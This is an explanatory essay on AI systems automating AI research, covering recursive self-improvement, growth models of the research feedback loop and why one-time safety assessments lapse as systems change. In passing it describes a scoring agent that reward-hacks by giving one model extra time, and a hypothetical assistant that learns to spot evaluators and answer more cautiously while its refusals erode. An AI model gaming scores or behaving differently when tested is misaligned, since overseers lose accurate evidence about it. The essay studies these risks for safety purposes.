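# AI systems that do AI research: recursive self-improvement and the limits of one-time safety assessment

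## AI that does AI research, and what a safety assessment covers

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do work that human staff would otherwise do to build new AI systems, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how leading AI companies now work this way, with each generation of their systems helping to build the next. One concern is that progress in AI could become self-reinforcing, because better systems would do better research. Another is that testers' safety judgement about one version of a system may not hold for the next version, or for a new system that the old one helped to build.

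As an ordinary example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model writes better code when its training data leaves out badly written programs. A model, in this field, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using a large body of examples. The researcher gives the question to four agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Its scaffold (some engineers say "harness") is the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model that turn it into an agent. The first agent writes the filter for the data. The second trains two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the full set. The third monitors both runs overnight and restarts the one that crashes. The fourth scores the two models on a set of programming problems and graphs the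 results.

In the morning the graph shows a much larger gain than she expected, so she opens the evaluator, the tests and grading code that determine whether a change or a model passes. She finds that the scoring agent gave the filtered model twice as long to answer. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI raises the measured score without doing what the score should reflect. With equal time limits the gain is smaller but doesn't disappear, and she decides to try the filter on a bigger model.

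### Who does which part of the research

The agents did nearly all the labour there, while the researcher chose the question and caught the error. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, proposes a way to track that division of labour. O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI's version covers only frontier AI companies and breaks their research into more than sixty tasks under six phases, which the website Envisioning lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

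Choosing the question is part of "decide". Planning a comparison between two small models is design, and writing the filter is building. In "run", staff start jobs, watch training for problems, keep large clusters of chips working, and keep the service that answers users' requests stable. Scoring the models and questioning the graph are analysis, and telling colleagues about the filter is communication.

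Denain, Kwon and Ho rated each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement. The three researchers call their ratings quite subjective, and they concede that AI might come to do research in ways that look nothing like the human workflow on their list. Agents may not need memos, for instance. Even so, the list includes work that the usual measures miss. The best known of those measures is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A long time horizon on self-contained problems is weak evidence that a system could coordinate five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

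Companies delegate building and running experiments to AI more than any other part of research. At the end of November 2026, the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, so people no longer make all the decisions about what to research.

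The speed of feedback probably explains much of this pattern, since a program passes or fails its tests within minutes, while a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. The researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2024) already thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas. Der Spiegel (2026) described much the same split, reporting that people still chose which part of the code the AI should improve and that developers at Anthropic, where AI wrote most of the code, still had to check it line by line.

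### Three things under one name

The worry about self-reinforcing AI progress predates these systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The phrase now means AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

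Good's first step is hard to fault. Getting from "can design a better machine" to "explosion" also requires that each round of improvement not be too much harder than the one before, a condition that growth models are meant to make exact. The subject remained abstract for decades. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) argues that it no longer is, because current systems can program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently over long periods.

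"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is the usual name for the process, and people attach it to at least three different things.

The loosest use of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) covers AI that assists human researchers. OpenAI has written of early signs of RSI in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An expert interviewed by Der Spiegel said that AI that writes code under human direction is not genuine RSI. OpenAI and the expert could agree on what the agents do and still disagree about whether it is RSI, because the expert's standard is stricter.

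AISI sets it at full automation, a research process that needs no human intervention at all.

The strictest use of the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) goes back to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he reserved it in the 2000s for improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. In this sense, RSI is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are better at building the next ones.

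AI research can be fully automated without recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense, and the reverse is also possible. One company's agents might do all the research and take a year to build each new model. If each model writes better prose and code than the last but is no better at research, the research is fully automated but its pace stays the same. At another company, human engineers might take part in every step, while the first model cuts the time to build the second from twelve months to six, and the second cuts the time to build the third to three. That process is recursive even though people are still involved. Showing RSI in the strict sense therefore requires comparing a system with its successor (a later version, or a new system that the earlier one helped to build) and finding that the successor is better at building successors, not just measuring how much of the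 work AI does.

A more graded scheme appeared in September 2026, when 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, posted a paper called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They hope that self-improving systems could bring down the rising cost of developing advanced models, as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains. Their five levels, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises, track how many decisions pass from people to the AI. With the data filter as an illustration:

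- **Level 1:** AI carries out an upgrade that people designed. An agent codes the filter to the researcher's specification.
- **Level 2:** AI diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. It notices that its code is poor and comes up with the filter.
- **Level 3:** AI decides what the model learns next, so it also chooses which programs to collect.
- **Level 4:** AI decides how the model adapts after deployment, for example by turning users' complaints about its code into lasting changes.
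- **Level 5:** AI can redesign the improvement process itself, including the way it searches for filters and picks the winners.

The researchers sorted 491 papers on this ladder and put 75.4% of them at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. A small experiment in which an agent rewrites its own search procedure can qualify for Level 5, so the label does not imply runaway progress. Sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots, applies the scheme more carefully. It places its own loop at the first three levels and counts a gain as self-improvement only when the gain is measured against a control lineage, a separate line of versions used for comparison.

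Even at Level 5, the roadmap lets people set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant computing resources and veto releases, as The Rundown AI points out. A company could reach Level 5 without being fully automated in AISI's sense. It could also move very fast at Level 1, where agents only execute human designs.

### A loop that runs through people and machines

Good's argument easily suggests a single program rewriting its own code. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls this the legacy view in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* and thinks it gets the mechanism wrong. One of his examples is the gradient, the set of numbers used in training to determine which way to adjust each weight. Practitioners once derived gradients by hand for every new family of models, which was slow and error-prone. Theano, a software library, and its successors automated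 the mathematics, which let far more people build neural networks.

Drexler sees the same kind of change in many parts of AI research at once, including tuning a model's settings, writing low-level code for chips, tracking experiments and searching the literature. Each tool removes some friction, and many of the tools are AI systems that improve through the research they speed up. In his view, removing one bottleneck brings only an incremental gain, but removing all of them would be a revolution.

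With the data filter, such a loop can close without any agent editing itself. The four agents' weights don't change overnight, but the filter shapes the bigger model, which may replace them as the company's research agent and would then write the next filter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" in RSI as purely structural, meaning that the process refers back to itself, whatever its parts are. It lists data and the division of labour among many agents, along with changes to code and designs, as channels through which improvement can recur.

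Drexler holds that open, steerable arrangements of tools offer as much practical value as a single autonomous agent, at lower risk. A loop with many parts does give people many places to intervene, but it also gives changes many routes from one generation to the next, and there may be no single moment at which anyone reviews the whole. Much of the loop runs under internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before any public release. An agent that is never released can still shape the models the company does release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

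### What testers test, and what they claim

Testers start a safety assessment by choosing a version of the model, usually a snapshot, which is a copy with its weights fixed. AISI and its US counterpart jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before deployment and published the results in December 2024. In November 2025, AISI reported on the alignment of two Claude models and a pre-release snapshot of a third, Opus 4.5.

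The weights alone do not determine what counts as a version, though. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps submitting untested patches, diagnoses the habit and adds a standing instruction to its own prompt to run tests first. Its weights stay the same, but its behaviour changes on every later task. A reminder that lasted for one submission would not have changed later behaviour. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between local improvement, which ends with the episode, and persistent adaptation, which carries over. It adds a third category, recursive development, in which a change alters how the system generates, evaluates or admits later updates. Better performance does not establish in any of these cases that the system is still as safe as it was. An assessment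 therefore has to specify the model, the scaffold and whatever the agent has saved in the scaffold.

Some safety tests measure ability, for instance at cyberattacks or in biology. Others measure how well safeguards such as refusals and filters resist a determined user. A third group measures tendencies, meaning what a system does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. AISI has run tests of this kind to see whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

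When testers want to find the most that a model can do, they remove obstacles. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes cyber tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, and one challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models. Repeated runs are useful because an agent may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI also found in July 2026 that raising the usual cap on the computing budget changes measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. A score therefore describes a model with a particular scaffold and computing budget, and someone with a better scaffold or a larger budget may get more out of the same weights.

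The published report can therefore support only a narrow claim, such as that this version, under these conditions, did not reach this level on these tests. Concluding that the model is safe enough to release requires a further argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use, and AISI ties its own definition to a particular training or deployment context. The simplest kind rests on the model's inability to cause serious harm. For cyberattacks, the argument would be roughly that serious harm requires certain skills, the tests cover those skills, and the model failed the tests even with a good scaffold and a generous budget, so it cannot do serious harm of this kind. Each step can be disputed, and the argument no longer holds once a model passes the tests.

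Developers plan for that moment with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI places fully automated AI research and development at its "Critical" level. One indicator, The Rundown AI reports, is a sustained run of model generations that each take a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. At that point, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards and security controls. This threshold concerns speed, while the Chinese researchers' ladder concerns who makes the decisions, so a system's place on one does not determine its place on the other.

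A static assessment is a safety judgement made about one fixed version of a system and not renewed as the system changes. It can be thorough, and it can take the form of a full safety case. The term is unrelated to "static analysis" in programming, which means inspecting a program's code without running it. A static assessment usually does involve running the model, often many times.

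## Growth models of the feedback loop

A one-time assessment goes out of date sooner when successor systems arrive sooner. How soon they would arrive depends on whether AI research done by AI settles at a higher speed, keeps accelerating, or accelerates for a while and then slows. I. J. Good assumed continued acceleration. Economists are more cautious because other technologies have helped improve themselves without runaway growth (better chips run better chip-design software, for example). Most recent models of the AI feedback loop adapt economist Charles Jones's 1995 growth theory, in which new ideas get harder to find as the stock of old ones grows.

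### The standard equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work with two quantities. A is software quality, roughly how much useful AI a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips. E is effective research labour, whether people or machines supply it. Quality then grows as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the quality gained per unit of time. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

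growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much a bigger workforce helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of quality halves the growth rate that the same workforce can achieve. An industry staffed by people has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

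Full automation changes where E comes from. Suppose AI systems can do everything that researchers do, and a software improvement halves the compute needed to run one of them. The same chips now run twice as many. Effective labour is then proportional to quality, E = kA for some constant k, and substituting this into the growth rate leaves

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every gain in quality raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, quality grows at a steady exponential rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, and a fully automated loop speeds up only if r is above 1. The ratio is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r were 2, doubling all the effort ever spent would make software four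 times as good.

The step from A to E is straightforward when better software means more copies of the same researcher. When it means a smarter system instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that effective labour rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Ord (2026) uses the term "labour explosion" for what the standard equation models, and treats it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also use their automated researchers to improve intelligence itself.

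### Seventeen months or nine years

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three fields of AI. Doubling the workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. Doubling quality divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or about 2.01. Under full automation the two happen together, so each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

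The first doubling of quality is set at 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. The second takes about 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, quality has risen 512-fold and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

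Halving λ to 0.70, with everything else unchanged, reverses the result. Doubling the workforce now multiplies the growth rate by only 1.62, which isn't enough to offset the division by 2.01, so each doubling takes about 24% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of quality | λ = 1.40: months it takes | Months elapsed | λ = 0.70: months it takes | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
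| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 36.2 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 25.1 | 111.1 |

At month 17, software is about 500 times better in the faster case and eight times better in the slower one. The slower case is still rapid progress by the standards of most industries, but it takes more than nine years to reach the same 512-fold gain.

The 17-month figure also depends on the length of the first doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress that include 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year. Starting at 3 times a year gives about 29 months, and starting at 10 gives about 14.

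The λ estimate of 1.40 is higher than Jones's theory allows. In that theory λ cannot exceed 1, since two teams working side by side should accomplish at most twice as much as one. The high estimate suggests that something other than the workforce was also growing over the period, and that its effect is being attributed to the workforce. Although r determines whether the loop accelerates, it doesn't determine how fast. If r stays the same but λ is capped at 1, β falls to about 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

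### Estimating r from past progress

Ho and Whitfill estimated λ and β from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They compared the growth of software efficiency in each field with the number of papers published, their proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% credible interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1.

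They also tried a measure of research inputs that doesn't depend on papers. If progress has been steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, total inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while training efficiency grew about threefold. This puts r at roughly 0.96, just below 1, for the only field whose interval was entirely above 1 under the earlier measure.

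Counts of language papers and company staff numbers are both poor measures of research effort. The paper count leaves out computer vision research, which contributed a good deal to language models, including the "residual connections" that most of them now use. The staff numbers leave out academics. Ho and Whitfill think that academic inputs grew more slowly than company inputs and, if so, including them would raise r. To measure research output, they had only average rates of progress, so they had to assume a constant pace, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

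The most serious problem is probably that computing power and research ideas grew together. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives large gains over older designs at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from bigger computers, and Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when compute is fixed or growing slowly, as it would be in a software-only loop. However, most estimates leave out gains from post-training (further training after the main run) and from better scaffolds, and including these would raise r.

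The estimates also use training efficiency, whereas the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a finished model needs to do its work. Nobody knows whether the returns to research effort are the same for both. r can't stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually approach physical and computational limits, and a value above 1 today doesn't show how far off those limits are.

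### Compute for experiments

The standard equation omits the compute needed to test ideas, and Ho and Whitfill show how much this can matter. Suppose a 1% increase in compute raises research effort by two-thirds of a percent, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by one-third of a percent. Automation multiplies labour but not compute, so the feedback loop sustains itself only if r/3 exceeds 1. Central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, which puts r/3 between 0.4 and 0.6, too low to sustain the loop.

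That blend assumes that the two inputs can replace each other to a particular degree. A team short of chips can design its experiments more carefully, or run small ones and extrapolate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) measures how far this can go with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. A high σ means that the company can easily replace one input with the other. At σ = 0 it must use them in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels.

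When σ is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, and the condition for an explosion is r above 1, as before. When σ is 1, the discounted version of that condition applies. When σ is below 1, compute caps effective research effort however much labour there is. Software quality could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as it improved. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could have produced an explosion if ideas behaved that way.

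They estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When they measured raw compute, the estimate was 2.58, which means labour substitutes easily for compute. When they instead measured how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, it was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour cannot substitute for compute at all.

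The two calculations disagree because they use different prices. Over the decade, computation became much cheaper relative to a researcher, and companies shifted their spending towards it. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on a product as its price falls are substituting it for something else, which gives a high σ. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single experiment near their scale became more expensive relative to a researcher, even as computation got cheaper. Measured by the price of such experiments, the same shift in spending gives a low σ, because buyers who spend a larger share on a product as its price rises evidently can't do without it. The calculations therefore differ in whether they assume researchers need chips or frontier-scale experiments.

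The data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used one unit of compute on research for every three on training, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of the compute and final training runs took 10%, though the two sources may separate research from training differently. An error in the assumed ratio would not change the estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant. But if the true ratio drifted over the ten years, the frontier-experiments estimate could be badly distorted, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because their assumption holds the number of such experiments nearly fixed.

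Even a σ below 1 would permit a large speed-up before research effort reaches its ceiling. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives an example where σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take 12 days. Whitfill and Wu's conditions concern whether quality shoots towards infinity, but an intelligence explosion in the usual sense only requires compressing years of progress into months. A loop that fails their test might manage that for a while, then slow down because effort would stay at the ceiling while ideas kept getting harder to find.

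Training data could also become scarce. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace past 2028. AI research can cope better than most fields because an agent can quickly test a change to a program and learn from the result. Agents have fewer opportunities to do this in biology.

### Tasks that resist automation

In the worked example, AI does all of the research. Suppose instead that it does 80% of the work, ten times as fast as people would, and the remaining 20% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for the automated part and 20 for the rest, so it is only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 5 times.

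Automating more of the work therefore soon matters more than making the AI faster. If the AI goes from ten times to a hundred times as fast on the same 80% of the work, the overall speedup rises from 3.6 to 4.8 times. If it stays ten times as fast but automates 90% of the work, the overall speedup rises to 5.3 times. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones builds a general model from the same factors: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

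*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a feedback loop in which a 1% rise in the level of technology raises AI research input per unit of compute by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). Running more copies of a weak AI researcher helps only with the tasks it can already do.

The result depends heavily on the size of μ. If μ = 1, each doubling of the technology level halves the human-only share, from 20% to 10% to 5%, and so doubles the maximum overall gain, from 5 to 10 to 20. If μ = 0.1, one doubling only reduces the share from 20% to 18.7% and raises the maximum from 5 to about 5.4. The model leaves out bottlenecks in compute for experiments and training, so it covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

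Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest. The most likely candidates are the tasks that companies still leave to people, such as choosing which questions to pursue. Even a few hours of human judgement a week would probably slow research noticeably once everything else takes minutes, because those hours would make up most of the total time.

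### Steps that take time

Some steps take the same time however many workers are available. Training runs for leading models can last three months or more. In the worked example with λ = 1.40, each doubling of quality from the third on takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep to that schedule, developers would need to get several doublings out of each run or find gains that require no new run, such as repeated post-training of the same model.

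Ord has worked out how such delays change the mathematics. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain instantly began producing the next. In the worked example, each doubling then takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings take only about 19 months in total. Quality therefore reaches infinity at month 19, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and most read it as a sign that the model stops applying before then.

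Real feedback loops proceed in steps. A system helps build a successor, which starts contributing only when it is ready. Ord calls the time for one step the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the gains are.

Growth can still be faster than exponential, though. Suppose the exponents are the same, each generation lasts a fixed 4.5 months, and the first one doubles software quality. The second generation then multiplies quality by 2.3, the third by 2.8, and the next three by 3.7, 5.5 and 9.9. After six generations, or 27 months, the software is more than 2,600 times better. This growth is slower than in the smooth version, and quality never becomes infinite, but most people would still call it an explosion.

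An actual singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, with all the doublings complete by the end of year four. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, the size of the gain in each generation hardly matters, and even adding the same fixed amount every time is sufficient.

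(Readers who go on to Ord's paper should note that its r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β. The example gives about 1.39 on both definitions, but only because β happens to be close to 1.)

A loop's generation time can be hours for an agent that edits its own scaffold, but it is years for a loop that depends on a new generation of chips. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any loop could be made arbitrarily short, so a period of ever-faster growth would probably end when developers ran out of ways to shorten the loop.

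The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is also limited. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. With a thousandfold increase in researchers and λ = 1.40, the standard equation gives progress almost 16,000 times as fast, with software quality doubling every 12 minutes. The worked example avoids this absurd result only because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump.

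The equation goes wrong here because it places no limit on how far people can divide up research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds such a limit. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Adding engineers won't achieve this, because somebody has to find an improvement, build it and test it before the next round can begin. Effective research is therefore limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work side by side, such as software that coordinates teams of agents.

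If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the overall technology frontier, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once rather than indefinitely. Evidence that r has been above 1, meaning that software improved faster than research inputs grew, doesn't show which case applies.

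Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Researchers could directly measure the limit on useful group size by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the size at which the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

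### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

The models so far assume a fixed stock of chips. Letting the stock grow makes acceleration easier to achieve but slower to arrive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens this technological feedback, as well as an economic feedback in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would alone.

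Cunningham and colleagues break the condition down for AI into feedback loops whose strengths add up. One is the software loop, in which better algorithms make better AI, which finds better algorithms. In another, revenue pays for bigger training runs and more data, and in a third, it pays for research compute. Growth accelerates if the total strength exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would not be enough on its own, but it could be if the revenue loops added another 0.4.

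Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress and found that fully automating software research, together with just 5% of research in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advanced fast enough. Both findings depend on automation that hasn't happened yet. Ord's objection also bears on the first finding, at least if the simulation lets the loop become arbitrarily fast. The more robust lesson is that an r somewhat below 1 in software would not rule out acceleration, but the acceleration would have to wait for chip factories and power plants, which take years to build.

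### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues study the current state of the feedback loop. They define a self-sustaining acceleration instead of recursive self-improvement. It occurs when AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The definition does not require full automation, so people could still be doing much of the work. Chan and colleagues consider such an acceleration necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

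It occurs only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research (the same r), how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They calculated that the condition holds if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%.

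So the software loop is at about 60% of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no such acceleration is under way, but they see ample evidence that the effect has been growing and don't rule out crossing the threshold in the near future. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, and the 15% depends on r, which is uncertain. If the true r were half as large as assumed, the threshold would be 30%.

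Crossing the line would not guarantee sustained acceleration. Suppose training a model has two equal costs, and AI is good at reducing only one of them. Progress speeds up as that cost falls towards zero. By then, halving the total cost has doubled efficiency, and the other cost prevents further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider such spurts likely, since AI will be better at some parts of the job than others. A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, perfecting it can only double the speed.

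An acceleration could also remain narrow. The loop only needs AI to get better at finding better algorithms, and a program can easily check those. Skill at work that is harder to check might improve much more slowly because AI would lack data to learn from. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while the effect on the wider economy lagged behind.

Whitfill co-wrote three of the papers discussed here, and Wu, Davidson, Halperin and Trammell each worked on at least two, so the papers' agreement on the form of the equations is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Their authors openly acknowledge gaps in the data. Calculating r properly requires knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers, which would show most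 directly how much of the research workforce is already artificial.

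## Does approving one version cover the next?

Whether software takes 17 months or nine years to improve 512-fold, the system at the end is not the one tested at the start. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default, so it passes. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before the evaluation, so customers use the same model that the evaluators tested. CodeBot, however, keeps learning after release. Its weights change a little each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, and after six months the evaluation no longer describes the model that customers are using.

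The argument that the approval has lapsed runs as follows:

1. A safety assessment is evidence about the version that testers examined, under the conditions in which they examined it.
2. The system in use later differs from that version, because it learns or because its developers update or replace it.
3. Such differences can remove the property that made the system safe.
4. The original assessment contains no evidence about whether a particular later difference has done so.

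Therefore, the original approval does not by itself justify using the later system.

It is hard to dispute that an assessment is evidence only about the system tested. The claim that systems change afterwards is easier to dispute, because most released models have fixed weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts this, and in January 2026 it thought the most advanced models were still some way from learning during use. But even with fixed weights, an approval lasts only until the next release, and a company whose models help build their successors is always working towards that release. Memory, prompts and tools can also change while the weights stay the same.

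Training CodeBot to code better can remove its refusals, because both depend on the same weights and nothing protects the refusals during that training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites evidence that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can weaken a model's safety even when the examples are harmless. Agents that modify themselves have shown similar losses of safety in experiments.

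The last premise needs a small correction, because assessors can plan for later versions. Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (2025) ended with the conditions under which the same analysis would cover a future model. Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. An approval can therefore extend to a later model, but only after someone has checked that model against the conditions.

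All four premises are also true of a web browser. Browsers change every few weeks, but they can still be tested because their developers rerun the tests on each release. The comparison is fair, so the premises show only that an approval needs renewing. How well renewal works for AI depends on why the old approval lapsed, which can happen in at least five ways.

### The system changes while people use it

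CodeBot's approval can become outdated even if no one attacks it and no new version is released. It gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities as security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. It also refuses less, because users object to its refusals, often with good reason, and its training rewards user satisfaction. It may also learn to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously. In that case, repeating the original tests might not reveal the other two changes.

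By March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, a commercial product was doing something close to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor retrains Composer, the model behind its coding assistant, on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from real sessions, converts the reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. Unlike CodeBot, which changes continuously, Composer is a rapid series of frozen models, because its weights stay fixed between releases.

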